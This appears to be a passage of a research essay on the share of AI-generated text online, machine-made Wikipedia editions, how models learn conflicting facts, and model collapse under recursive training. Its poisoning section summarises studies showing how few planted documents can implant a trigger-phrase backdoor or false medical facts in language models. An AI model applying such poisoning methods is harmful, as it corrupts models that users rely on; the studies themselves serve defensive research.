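*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center data essay, used Open Pangram to test 490,000 English pages from Common Crawl. In July 2026, 10% of the pages showed significant signs of AI writing or editing. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) used a commercial version of Pangram to test the longest paragraph in the oldest saved copy of each English page sampled from the Internet Archive. By mid-2025, about 35% of newly published websites were generated or AI-assisted. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing agency Graphite, used three detectors to test 55,400 English articles from Common Crawl and classified half of recent ones as primarily AI-generated.

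| Survey | Pages | What counts | Share | Detector errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All languages, August 2026 | Generated or edited | 24% | Corrected |
| Visokay and colleagues | English only, August 2026 | Generated or edited | 32.8% | Corrected |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, July 2026 | Significant signs of AI writing or editing | 10% | Raw count |
| Bestvater and colleagues | The same, with a date after ChatGPT's release | Significant signs of AI writing or editing | 35% | Raw count |
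| Dolezal and colleagues | English, newly archived, mid-2025 | Generated or assisted | 35% | Raw count |
| Graphite | English articles published in early 2026 | More than half generated or assisted | 50% | Average of three raw counts |

Much of the spread arises because some surveys count only new pages and others count all pages. A crawl contains many pages too old to have been written with a chatbot. In Bestvater and colleagues' data, the share of pages flagged by the detector rises from 10% to 35% when they keep only pages dated after November 2022. If these newer pages made up 26% of the crawl, and the detector wrongly flagged 1% of the older ones, the overall share would be about 10%. This is only a consistency check, because just 10–15% of pages carry a publication date, and Pew Research Center warns in its methodology that they are not a random subset.

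Graphite included only pages that have a publication date, carry the hidden markup that identifies an article to search engines, and look like an article or a list. Publishers who want search traffic have the most reason both to add that markup and to generate text cheaply. Graphite's 50% figure is therefore weak evidence about manuals, forum threads or product pages.

The surveys also define generated text differently. Graphite counts an article if most of its text is AI-written or AI-assisted, whereas Dolezal and colleagues' 35% includes any page that their detector labelled as assisted. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) cautions that the line between human and machine writing is fuzzier than Graphite's chart suggests. In Graphite's sample, Pangram found AI-assisted text in only 1.9% of articles, and GPTZero labelled only 6.4% as mixed. Either few articles are mixed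 or the detectors tend to label mixed articles as simply human or AI. Graphite didn't test the detectors on drafts that a person had rewritten.

Correcting for detector errors changes these estimates only modestly. Graphite's detectors wrongly flagged less than 2% of older articles and missed, on average, less than 2% of the articles the company generated itself, so the correction would leave its 50% estimate almost unchanged. The 10% in the Pew essay would rise to 12.6%, assuming a detector sensitivity of 72.5% and a false positive rate of 1%.

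It is unclear why Visokay and colleagues arrived at 32.8% and the Pew researchers at 10%, since both used the same detector on English pages from the same archive, one month apart. The raw counts already differ. With a false positive rate of 4.5% and any sensitivity between 66% and 100%, the 32.8% estimate implies that the detector flagged between 25% and 36% of English-only pages.

Visokay and colleagues extracted the main text and dropped short pages, while the Pew researchers used the full body text, which can include menus and other standard wording that might dilute the signs of AI writing. The Pew researchers also chose a threshold that brought the detector's results close to those of a commercial version. At that threshold, it flagged only about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. Dropping short pages can't explain the whole gap between the two estimates. Even if none of the excluded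 pages contained generated text, and English pages were excluded at the average rate, 32.8% would still come to about 19% of all English pages. The different thresholds and text extraction may account for the rest, but neither team has tested this. Until somebody does, the share of English pages with generated or AI-edited text is best treated as between a tenth and a third.

Both teams rank the domain types in the same order. In the Pew sample for the first half of 2026, the detector flagged 9.4% of .com pages, 4.6% of .org pages and about 1% of .edu and .gov pages. The .edu and .gov figures are based on very little data. The detector flagged about five of the 669 .gov pages in the sample.

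#### Has the growth stopped?

Graphite reports that the generated share of new articles has stayed near 50% since early 2025, while Visokay and colleagues report that the generated share of all pages has been rising faster than before. Both findings could be true. If half of new pages are generated but a quarter of existing pages are, the generated share of existing pages keeps rising as new pages replace old ones.

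In a simple model, the generated share of all pages, s, changes each year by r(n − s), where n is the generated share of new pages and r is the fraction of pages that new ones replace each year. In Graphite's figures, n was 36% one year after ChatGPT's release and 48% after two years, so it averaged roughly 36% between February 2023 and January 2025. Visokay and colleagues' English-only figure for s averaged about 9% in that period, 27 points below n. From January 2025 to August 2026, n was about 50% and s averaged about 24%, a gap of 26 points. With a constant r, s should have grown at about the same rate in both periods, but its growth rose from 6.7 to 10.8 points a year.

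So the plateau in articles probably doesn't extend to the rest of the web. Shops, local businesses and other sites that don't publish dated articles may have started using models later. Owners may also be rewriting old pages, which would raise the overall share without adding new pages, or the crawler may be picking up new pages faster than before.

#### Whether the added text is wrong

A larger share of generated text harms a niche only if the generated pages contain errors, and Dolezal and colleagues are among the few who checked for them. They used a language model to extract up to five factual claims from each website, and 50 people recruited online looked for evidence. The share of refuted claims did not rise significantly in months with more AI text (correlation −0.19, p = 0.27).

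This is mildly reassuring about the web in general but is little evidence about sparse domains. The checkers could also answer that there was not enough evidence, and such claims didn't count as errors. Because they relied on established news, government and academic websites, they would most likely have put a false valve setting for an obscure pump in this category.

Dolezal and colleagues found that pages with AI text were more similar to each other in meaning than other pages were, with average similarity scores of 0.070 and 0.053. This fits the third premise, that errors in generated text recur in the same form, but the measure compares whole pages on unrelated subjects and doesn't show whether they repeat the same mistakes.

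### Majorities in small-language Wikipedias

Wikipedia has editions in more than 340 languages. In some of them, most of the text appears to be machine-made, because anyone can publish there, a translation tool can produce an article in seconds, and few speakers are around to check it.

The Greenlandic edition of Wikipedia is the best-known case. According to MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (2025), Kenneth Wehr took over managing it about four years earlier and began by deleting almost everything. Wikimedia's Language Committee accepted a proposal to close the edition in September 2025. In Meta-Wiki's *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* (2025), the committee says that although about 60,000 people speak Greenlandic, only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades. Most articles were short or unintelligible, and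 machine translation had often produced nonsense, though the committee doesn't say how many articles were machine-translated. Chatbots didn't start the problem, since Wehr's deletions began before ChatGPT existed and the committee traces the early problems to experimental Greenlandic translation programs.

MIT Technology Review also audited the edition in Inuktitut, a related language spoken in Canada, and estimated that over two-thirds of the longer pages contained machine-translated portions. This figure counts pages with any machine-translated text, so the machine-translated share of the words could be lower. Volunteers who work on four African-language editions estimated that 40% to 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations, so these may or may not be the majority of articles.

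*The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff, 2024) examined 2,909 English Wikipedia articles created in August 2024. The detector GPTZero flagged 156 of them, or 5.4%, as AI-generated. Subtracting the 1% that the detector's threshold allowed for false positives gives the paper's estimate of 4.4%.

Large Wikipedia editions also have enough editors to enforce rules on generated text, which an edition with one active administrator could hardly do. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding 'Hallucinations' to Wikipedia Articles* describes how editors dealt with the Open Knowledge Association, a nonprofit that pays people to translate Wikipedia articles with language models and has published more than 1,500 of them. The editor Ilyas Lebleu checked a few translations and found swapped sources and unsourced sentences. One draft cited a specific page of a book for the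 origins of a French noble family, but that page didn't mention the family. Editors then agreed to block any of the association's translators who kept adding material that failed verification after four warnings in six months.

#### Older bot articles

In some Wikipedia editions, most articles were machine-made long before language models. In *How Good is Your Wikipedia?*, Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues (2026) cleaned every edition except English the way developers clean raw web text, removing text in the wrong script, exact duplicates and near-duplicates. This eliminated about 30% of the articles but only 12% of the characters, since most of the deleted articles were very short. In Yorùbá, exact duplicates alone made up almost 60% of the articles, and many consisted of a single word meaning "reference".

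Much of the rest came from bots, programs that typically create large numbers of articles from a template. Tatariya and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that bots wrote 99% of the articles in Cebuano, 90% of those in Waray (both languages of the Philippines) and 68% of those in Swedish. Swedish has many writers, so a machine-made majority can also arise because one person runs a program.

Software that looks for near-identical text finds most bot articles, because a bot inserts a place name and a population figure into the same sentences thousands of times. Across editions, the share of near-duplicates that the researchers removed correlated at 0.63 with the estimated share of bot articles. This kind of filter doesn't catch machine translations, because their wording is new every time. The script filter catches only untranslated leftovers, such as an Assamese article on Alexander Fleming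 that was mostly a copy of the English one. Tatariya and colleagues say that machine-translated text is hard to deal with in these languages without human evaluation. Their 30% therefore doesn't measure recent AI translation and shouldn't be added to the figures for Inuktitut or the African languages.

They also trained small models on the raw and cleaned editions to see whether the deleted text had been useful. For Cebuano, which has 6.1 million articles, cleaning improved topic classification by 12%. For Acehnese, which has only 13,000, cleaning removed over half of the articles and the score fell by a similar amount. When they instead adapted a larger multilingual model to Acehnese, the cleaned text worked better. Repetitive machine-made text can apparently help a small model that has almost nothing else to learn from.

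Having few documents does not automatically mean that most of them are machine-generated. Tatariya and colleagues sorted Wikipedia editions into four quality groups, and 113 of the editions in the best group are in languages with very few resources. They take this as a sign that dedicated communities look after those editions. The Greenlandic edition had a tool for producing text but nobody to maintain the output, and the lack of maintainers seems to matter at least as much as the tool.

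These cases show that premise 2 can hold, but they apply only partly to technical facts. The main damage in Greenlandic was to the language itself. A bad translation of an article about a river may still give the river's correct length, and a corpus usually contains the original article in a more widely used language. When a generated page gives the wrong setting for a dosing pump, there may be no widely available original with the correct setting.

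### No count by technical subject

The surveys sort web pages by links, language, domain type, length or date, but none sorts them by technical subject. The closest data are on kinds of publication. Visokay and colleagues cite a study of 186,000 articles from 1,500 American newspapers, about 9% of which showed AI use, mostly in small local papers. They also cite work on scientific abstracts, preprints and peer reviews. These studies show that AI use varies between kinds of writing, but they don't measure how many of the pages about industrial valves or county court procedure are generated.

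The averages only loosely limit the share of generated text in individual subjects. If 24% of all pages are generated, up to 48% of pages could belong to subjects where generated text is the majority. That upper limit assumes that just over half the pages in those subjects are generated and that no pages in other subjects are. It is also possible that no subject has a generated majority.

A bigger survey of the same kind would not show how common generated text is in a niche. Visokay and colleagues tested about 72,000 pages per archive, out of an average of 1.6 billion with enough text. If every page were equally likely to be selected, a sample of that size would have about a one in 200 chance of including any of the 110 pages about the dosing pump. To measure a niche, someone would have to collect every page about the subject and judge whether each one was generated. For 110 pages, a person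 who knows the pump could do this by hand, and could also record which pages give the wrong setting and whether they all give the same wrong setting.

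## What a model learns when true and false statements compete

When pages about the dosing pump disagree, a model might learn the setting given by the majority, the one in the better-written text, or the one that fits best with the rest of its training data. Counting the pages is therefore not enough to predict which setting it learns. Experiments give some support to all three possibilities. When the errors are all alike, the number of pages giving each setting matters most, so much of the worry depends on premise 3, that the errors in generated text recur in the same form. Language models share mistakes far more often than chance would produce, though most of the evidence comes from multiple-choice tests.

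### Scattered errors and errors that follow a rule

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. In one version of the corpus, every incorrect solution contained a random error. In another, all incorrect solutions to a given type of problem followed the same false rule, such as expanding a(b + c) as ab + c.

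Researchers usually test such models by comparing the probability of the correct solution with that of one incorrect solution. Krestnikov warns that this comparison automatically favours the correct solution when errors can take many forms. Suppose half the solutions in the training text are correct and each of the rest contains one of ten equally likely, unpredictable errors. A model that reproduces these frequencies gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and each wrong one 5%. The correct solution wins every pairwise comparison, but the model would still produce a wrong solution half the time.

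Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of every possible error and calculated the correct solution's share of the total. On this measure, a model that only reproduces frequencies scores exactly 50%.

| Parameters | Scattered errors: pairwise score | Scattered errors: correct share | Errors from one rule: correct share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
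| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

Only the largest of these models favoured correct solutions over scattered errors, and its margin was nine points, not the 37 that the pairwise score suggests. Small models give some probability to wrong solutions absent from their training data, so their low shares don't mean that they favoured errors. Even a 3.5-million-parameter model trained on similar problems without any errors scored only 64%.

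No model in the table favoured the truth over a false rule. The correct shares against a false rule are slightly below 50% mainly because the false solutions were a little shorter, which makes them more probable. Larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, showed the same pattern, with correct shares of 55–57% against scattered errors and 49–51% against a false rule.

Krestnikov also changed names in Wikipedia paragraphs consistently, so that every "France" became "Japan". Models with up to 86 million parameters favoured the true paragraph in only 46–49% of pairs. The pairwise score is fair here because each paragraph had only one false version. One exception was a false rule that altered only the first multiplication in a calculation. The correct share against it was 55.6% at 86 million parameters, and Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this.

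Krestnikov has since withdrawn the stronger claims made in the first version of the paper. One was that models resist a false system more strongly when it is more complicated. The main evidence was a rise in the pairwise score from 47% to 79% when the errors came from two false rules instead of one. But the correct share barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%, so the rise came from splitting the errors into two forms.

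When the errors followed a rule, the models favoured whichever solution was more frequent. With 40% correct and 60% false solutions, the smallest model favoured the false one in 72% of pairs, and with 20% correct it did so in 90%. Scattered errors had less effect. With four scattered errors for each correct solution, the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution a 36% share, although only 20% of the solutions were correct.

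### Sixty wrong values for one pump

In the pump example, 50 statements give the true setting of 4 bar and 60 give the false setting of 6 bar. A model that reproduces these frequencies puts about 45% of the probability on 4 bar and 55% on 6 bar. If it always outputs the most probable answer, it gives 6 bar every time.

Now suppose the 60 wrong statements give 60 different values. Each wrong value has less than 1% of the probability, while 4 bar still has 45%, so the most probable answer is correct. This same automatic advantage makes the pairwise score misleading as a measure of preference. The advantage does help the engineer, but it depends on how the system chooses its answers. If the system draws them at random according to their probabilities, it will still be wrong slightly more than half the time.

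The situation is probably worse for the valve setting than for a mathematical problem. A model can learn the rule behind correct algebra solutions from thousands of other problems, but a manufacturer's choice follows no rule. The error, however, may well follow a simple one, which is to give an obscure pump the setting of the most popular pump. A model could learn that rule from pages about many different pumps.

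Krestnikov tested a similar case, using a corpus in which a digit visible in the problem determined which of about ten errors appeared, so a model could learn to predict the error. In models with 418 million parameters or more, the correct share fell to between 43% and 45%. The correct solution was still more likely than the error the digit indicated, and received 65% of their combined probability in the model with 474 million parameters. The low overall share might reflect weaker arithmetic rather than a shift towards the false system. The experiment therefore shows that predictable errors can remove the advantage of the truth, but not that models learn to favour those errors.

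These models are tiny by current standards, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial ones. The experiments also trained the models on many examples of each kind of problem. If the pump's setting appears too rarely for a model to learn it, the model could answer with the famous pump's 6 bar even without the generated pages.

### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Premise 3 holds only if the models that write the pages tend to give the same wrong value. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two large collections of multiple-choice answers. They counted how often two models picked the same wrong option when both answered a question wrongly.

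In the first collection, with 71 models, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. In the second, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. As models improve, they may therefore make fewer mistakes but have a larger share of them in common.

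Using models from several families helps only a little. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026), 15 open models judged whether claims were true. In one comparison, the correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 when they came from the same family and 0.26 when they came from different families. Both models accepted the same false claim in 9.8% of cases within families and 8.9% across them.

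Models can agree on wrong answers even more often in a specialised subject. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions that legal experts had checked. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Questions that only one or two models missed may inflate this figure, since a few answers can easily coincide. But the shared errors still made majority voting less accurate. A vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though 98.4% of the questions had a right answer from at least one model. If many different models write the pages in a niche, their errors won't necessarily cancel out.

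Multiple-choice tests probably exaggerate the problem, because they offer every model the same few wrong answers, one of which is often tempting, whereas a page about a pump can give any number. Some apparent errors may also be mistakes in the answer key. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) raises this possibility about a question on which all the models it tested rejected the official answer. The limited evidence from free-form answers is mixed. According to *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026), 55% of the invented software names of one kind came from several models, but only 25% of those of another kind did.

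*MSQA* (2026), a test of local knowledge in many languages, found that the most common type of failure often occurred when a model knew the general topic but substituted a more globally familiar answer. A model would make this kind of error if it was asked about an obscure pump and gave the setting for a popular one.

#### How much agreement the false value needs

The earlier algebra assumed that all wrong pages give the same value. To relax this, let e be the share of generated pages that are wrong, and t the share of those wrong pages that give the most common wrong value. With A authoritative documents and G generated pages, the false value leads when etG is greater than A + (1 − e)G, or

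(e(1 + t) − 1)G > A.

If t is 1, more than half of the generated pages must be wrong for the false value to lead, as before. If 60% of pairs of wrong answers agree, as in Kim and colleagues' first collection, the most common wrong answer must account for at least 60% of wrong answers, so t is at least 0.6. When t is 0.6, more than 62.5% of generated pages must be wrong for the false value to lead, and when t is 0.42, the threshold is about 70%. For the pump, with ten authoritative documents and 100 generated pages, at least 69 generated pages must be wrong if t is 0.6, and at least 78 if t is 0.42.

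Generated text in general is much more accurate than that. In *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), a model acting as judge found factual errors in 1.8% of real documents and in 15.1% and 8.7% of two sets of synthetic ones. But most of those documents presumably didn't depend on a single obscure number. Pages a model wrote with the pump manual at hand would mostly be right, but pages it wrote from memory could easily be wrong more than 70% of the time, because the model may never have learned the setting.

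So premise 3 is plausible mainly for facts that models don't know and that resemble something more famous.

### Whether well-written text has an advantage

The style of conflicting texts, as well as their number, can influence what a model learns. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) invented 1,000 people and gave each two conflicting sets of personal details. For each person, five biographies in one style stated the first set, and five in another style stated the second. They trained an existing seven-billion-parameter model on all the biographies, then checked which set it assigned a higher probability. Each style gave only one version of a person's details, so the problem with pairwise scores doesn't arise.

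The model favoured newspaper style over the style of novels in 64% of comparisons and over that of social media posts in 61%. It favoured correct spelling over poor spelling in 60%. It had no clear preference between newspapers and scientific reports. It favoured newspapers over novels in 80% of comparisons about birth dates but only 55% of those about employers. Across a family of models, the preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size.

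Generated text is usually correctly spelled and fairly formal. This gives it no obvious advantage over a manual, which is also formal, but it may have one over a forum post by a technician who has repaired the pump for years, or over a badly scanned data sheet full of misread characters. Li and colleagues always used equal numbers of documents in the two styles, so their results don't show how many correct but carelessly written posts would outweigh one polished but false document.

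The researchers' explanation is that models learn which kinds of text tend to agree with everything else. To test it, they attributed conflicting biographies to two groups of invented newspapers, then added biographies that supported one group more often than the other. The model came to favour the group with more support, even when each group had made exactly one statement about a person. Its original preference for newspaper style over novel style disappeared when the researchers gave both equal support, and reversed when the ratio was nine to one in favour of novels. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023) had already found that models absorb new statements more strongly when the statements appear to come from a source that was reliable in earlier training.

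This mechanism could help or harm a sparse domain, and nobody seems to have tested which it does. If generated pages often contradicted the rest of the corpus, a model might learn to give less weight to text that looks generated. But most generated pages about well-documented subjects are probably right, so a model could learn from them that this style is reliable, and then give the same weight to an incorrect generated page about the pump.

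No one appears to have repeated Li and colleagues' experiment on current models either. It covered only invented biographies and models that had already finished pretraining. *From Style to Facts* (2025), a later study of how models learn new facts, found that text in the style of Wikipedia articles worked much less well than question-and-answer pairs, and that numbers were generally hard to learn. It didn't test conflicting facts against each other, but it suggests that a formal style is not always the best way to teach a model a valve setting.

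Conflicts in the training text may also make a model harder to correct afterwards. *DYNAMICQA* (Marjanović, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested three models with about seven billion parameters on facts that change over time or that people dispute. The models' answers about these facts were less certain than their answers about stable ones, and a passage containing a different answer was less likely to change them. An engineer who pastes the right page of the manual into a question might therefore be less likely to get the correct setting if the model has learned two settings for the valve. The comparison is loose, because an outdated fact was once true.

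Models have similar trouble with conflicting documents supplied by a user. *The SMeL Test* (2025) found that no model consistently put reliable sources ahead of unreliable ones, though models that reason before answering did better. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), repeating a statement made models more likely to accept it, even when all the copies came from the same social media user. Telling models to consider credibility and repetition weakened this bias in one family of models but didn't fully restore that family's usual ranking of sources. These tests concern text in a prompt, and repetition during training may work differently.

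### What small amounts of planted text can do

Studies of data poisoning show that very little text can change a model. In the largest, Souly, Rando and colleagues (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added a few hundred documents designed to make a model produce gibberish in response to a particular phrase. At every model size, 250 documents were enough, but 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

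This conflicts less than it seems to with Gu and colleagues' finding that a fact's frequency determines whether a model learns it. In the main comparison, each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the frequency of the 250 documents fell from about 21 per billion tokens for the smallest model to about one per billion for the largest. Under Gu and colleagues' power law, the frequency a model needs falls slightly faster than this as the model grows, so a constant number of documents would be enough at every size. But Souly and colleagues also halved and doubled the amount of ordinary text for their two smaller models and again found little difference, which fits the law less well.

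The figure of 250 planted documents is a poor guide to the pump case, because nothing else in the training data taught the models how to respond to the special phrase. The planted documents were also uniform and taught a single, simple behaviour. Generated pages about a pump vary, and some are correct, while the manual contradicts the others. Changing what a model states as fact seems to take more text. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), researchers typically needed between 2,000 and 10,000 generated documents to implant false facts in existing models, and less plausible facts took more. Many of those facts presumably contradicted things the models already knew. A false valve setting is plausible, and a model may know nothing that contradicts it, so fewer documents might be enough.

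Accidental contamination also has advantages over planted text in influencing a model, because it can accumulate for years without anyone intending harm and can repeat errors that models already tend to make. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text gradually weakened a planted behaviour, but there may be very little clean text about a pump with only ten good documents.

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied false facts more directly in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*. They added generated medical misinformation to a widely used training dataset. According to NYU Langone, the medical centre where the team works, replacing as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly increased the risk of harmful answers. In a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, that share would be about 39,000 documents of average length, some 650 times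 as many as the 60 wrong pages about the pump. The researchers also chose the false content deliberately, whereas many accidental errors would never hurt a patient.

Popular medical benchmarks failed to detect the corrupted models, which may be the most worrying result for a niche field. A separate system that compared answers with a database of established medical relationships detected 91.9% of the harmful content in a simulation. Medicine has such databases because many people maintain them. Before a similar system could check answers about the pump, someone would have to enter the correct setting from the manual into a database.

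## What repeated training on model output does

Premise 5 is that later models repeat the errors of earlier ones and make them worse. If a model writes pages about the dosing pump, the next model learns from those pages and may write more like them. Researchers usually study a simplified version of this process, in which each model trains on the output of the one before. In theory, rare content disappears first, although this can take many generations. In experiments, small language models became worse at predicting text, lost rare words and gave more wrong answers to school-level questions within 10 to 15 generations. None of these experiments tracked a rare technical fact across generations.

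### How a rare statement drops out

Suppose a corpus consists of 10,000 statements, and one of them gives the setting of an obscure valve. An idealised model learns the frequency of every statement perfectly and generates a new corpus by drawing 10,000 statements at random. The chance that the valve setting is missing from the new corpus is

(1 − 0.0001)<sup>10,000</sup> ≈ 0.37.

A second model trained only on the new corpus would then give the setting a probability of zero. Neither it nor any later model could generate the setting unless somebody added outside data.

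If the setting survives, the new corpus may contain one copy or several. Each copy leaves a random number of copies in the next corpus, one on average. Let L<sub>n</sub> be the chance that a statement with a single copy has disappeared after n generations. To a close approximation,

L<sub>n+1</sub> = e<sup>L<sub>n</sub> − 1</sup>, with L<sub>0</sub> = 0.

A statement that starts with ten copies disappears only if all ten lines of copies die out, so the chance of losing it is L<sub>n</sub> to the tenth power.

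| Copies at the start | Lost after 1 generation | Lost after 5 | Lost after 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | Practically never | Practically never | Practically never |

The average number of copies stays the same, but after ten generations, 84% of the statements that began with one copy are gone, and the survivors have about six copies each. A rare false statement that happened to survive would multiply in the same way.

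*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) shows that this process ends only when every statement in the corpus is the same. The chance that a statement is the one left equals its original frequency, so the valve setting has a 99.99% chance of eventually being lost, though this may take a very long time. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) calculates the speed for simple distributions and finds that forgetting is slow when each generation draws many samples.

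Real models differ from this ideal in both directions. Experiments by Gu and colleagues showed that a small model may learn nothing about a fact that appears below a certain frequency. Such a fact can vanish in the first generation. But people ask models about particular subjects, so an obscure pump may get many more generated pages than random drawing would give it.

### Why the spread shrinks

A similar loss occurs with numbers. Suppose a model fits a bell curve, or Gaussian, to M measured values and draws M new values from the curve. The next model fits a curve to those values, and so on. Each time, the variance, which measures how spread out the values are, changes by a random factor:

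new variance = old variance × χ²<sub>M−1</sub>/(M − 1),

where χ²<sub>M−1</sub> is a chi-square variable with M − 1 degrees of freedom. The factor is 1 on average, so the expected variance never changes. Yet the variance shrinks to zero with probability one.

To see how both can be true, suppose a simpler case in which a coin toss decides whether each generation multiplies the variance by 1.5 or by 0.5. The average factor is 1, but one toss of each kind leaves 75% of the variance. After 20 generations with ten tosses of each kind, less than 6% remains. The average across all possible sequences stays at its original level because a few sequences, made up mostly of increases, end with very large variances.

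Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance converges to zero if the number of samples per generation, M, stays fixed. For large M, the variance typically falls by a fraction of about 1/M per generation, so it halves after roughly 70 generations with 100 samples and roughly 7,000 generations with 10,000 samples.

Ott's master's thesis, *Context Collapse* (2025), shows that the variance still vanishes if the number of samples grows linearly, and survives only if the number grows faster. But if each generation uses 100 more values than the last, the estimate above implies that the variance would take around 10<sup>30</sup> generations to halve, so a proof of eventual collapse may have no practical consequences. Ott also qualifies Shumailov and colleagues' result that the expected distance between the fitted curve and the original grows without limit, by showing that the distance settles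 at a finite value in almost every individual run.

Shumailov and colleagues' proofs assume that each generation trains only on the newest model's output. The paper originally stated this condition wrongly, and *Author Correction* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2025) fixed it. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) reports that, in simulations of 500 generations with ten samples each, training on the output of several recent models rather than only the newest delayed total collapse but did not prevent it.

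### The first language experiment

Shumailov and colleagues distinguish early model collapse, in which a model begins to lose information about rare content, from late collapse, in which its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less. Ott, following Schaeffer and colleagues, counts at least eight definitions of model collapse.

The paper names three sources of error that build up over the generations. The main one is finite samples, as in the example of the missing valve setting. The second is limited expressivity, where a model may be unable to represent the data correctly even with unlimited examples. For instance, a single bell curve cannot fit data with two separate peaks, and puts many values in the gap between them. The third is imperfect learning, which comes from biases in the training procedure. Finite samples can only remove a statement from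 the corpus or change how often it appears, whereas the other two sources can also create false statements.

The language experiment used OPT-125m, a model from Meta with 125 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The researchers fine-tuned it on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles with about two million tokens. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model generate the next 64 tokens after each block, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset and repeated the process for about ten generations. They ran each version of the experiment five times.

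The researchers measured perplexity on real WikiText-2 text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among at each step, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on the real articles reduced it from 115 to 34. When later generations trained on no original text, the models lost some performance, "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". This could mean a rise from 20 to 28, or a rise of 20 to 28 points, which would fit the starting value of 34 better. Either way, the later models still predicted Wikipedia text better than OPT-125m had before any fine-tuning. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in each generation, performance declined only slightly.

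The best-known result is a set of sample continuations of a passage on medieval church towers. The original fine-tuned model continued with more about architecture, the fifth generation produced a list of languages, and the ninth produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Repeated training made the text incoherent, but the first continuation was already false, since it described an 18th-century church as dating from the late 19th century.

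The researchers generated text with beam search, which probably contributed to the decline. Beam search keeps several candidate continuations and picks a highly probable one, so it tends to leave out unusual content. To test whether repetition in the output was the cause, the researchers penalised repeated phrases, but perplexity then doubled. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) reports a related test in which keeping only the samples to which a model assigned the highest probability caused collapse, while keeping a random half made no difference.

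Perplexity averages over all the text, so Shumailov and colleagues' experiment cannot show what happened to any particular fact. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* also counts rare words, which is slightly closer to tracking particular facts. With OPT-125m and WikiText-2, after ten generations of training on model output, perplexity had risen from 47 to 102 and 59% of the rare words remained. With 30% fresh text in each generation, 81% remained.

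A small model that generates text one character at a time did much worse, keeping only 4% of its original rare-word coverage by the sixth generation. Most of this loss occurred in the first generation, when the model misspelled most rare words. OPT-125m probably did better partly because its pretraining had already taught it many of those words. Pretraining could not restore an obscure pump's setting if no other text contained that setting.

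### What a missing tail costs the next model

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) calculated in *A Tale of Tails* how losing rare content limits what a later model can learn.

1. Rank all facts by how often they come up. The fact at rank i has a probability proportional to i<sup>−β</sup>, where β is greater than 1. A larger β means that rare facts make up less of the total.
2. A first model trains on T<sub>0</sub> real examples. It will mostly meet only facts with a probability of at least about 1/T<sub>0</sub>, which are those up to rank k ≈ T<sub>0</sub><sup>1/β</sup>. Its output therefore contains nothing beyond that rank.
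3. The facts beyond rank k together account for about k<sup>−(β−1)</sup> of all questions.
4. A second model trains on T examples from the first. It memorises every fact it meets and fails on all others.

Ignoring constant factors, the second model's error on real questions is

error ≈ T<sup>−(β−1)/β</sup> + k<sup>−(β−1)</sup>.

More generated examples reduce the first term but not the second. If β = 1.5 and the first model was trained on a million real examples, then k is 10,000 and the second term is 1%. A billion real examples would reduce the error to 0.1%. A billion generated examples would leave it at 1.1%, and no number of generated examples would bring it below 1%.

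Developers also often cut off the tail of the distribution on purpose. With top-p sampling, a model chooses only among the most likely tokens that together have, say, 90% of the probability. If a generator similarly left out the rarest 10% of facts, a model trained on its output could never get below 10% error.

After n successive generations, the second term is about n times as large, so a floor of 1% rises to about 10% after ten generations. Adding real data eventually removes the floor. If a share π of the examples is real, the error stops falling for a while, then starts falling again after about k<sup>β</sup>/π examples. With 2% real data in the example above, the error starts falling again at around 50 million examples.

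This theory describes average error over all questions, so one of its results could mislead someone interested in a niche. Dohmatob and colleagues show that adding real data on facts just beyond the cutoff restores normal learning, while adding data from much further down the tail is "worthless". That data is worthless for the average because the facts in between are still missing, but it may include the only document that matters to an engineer who needs the valve setting.

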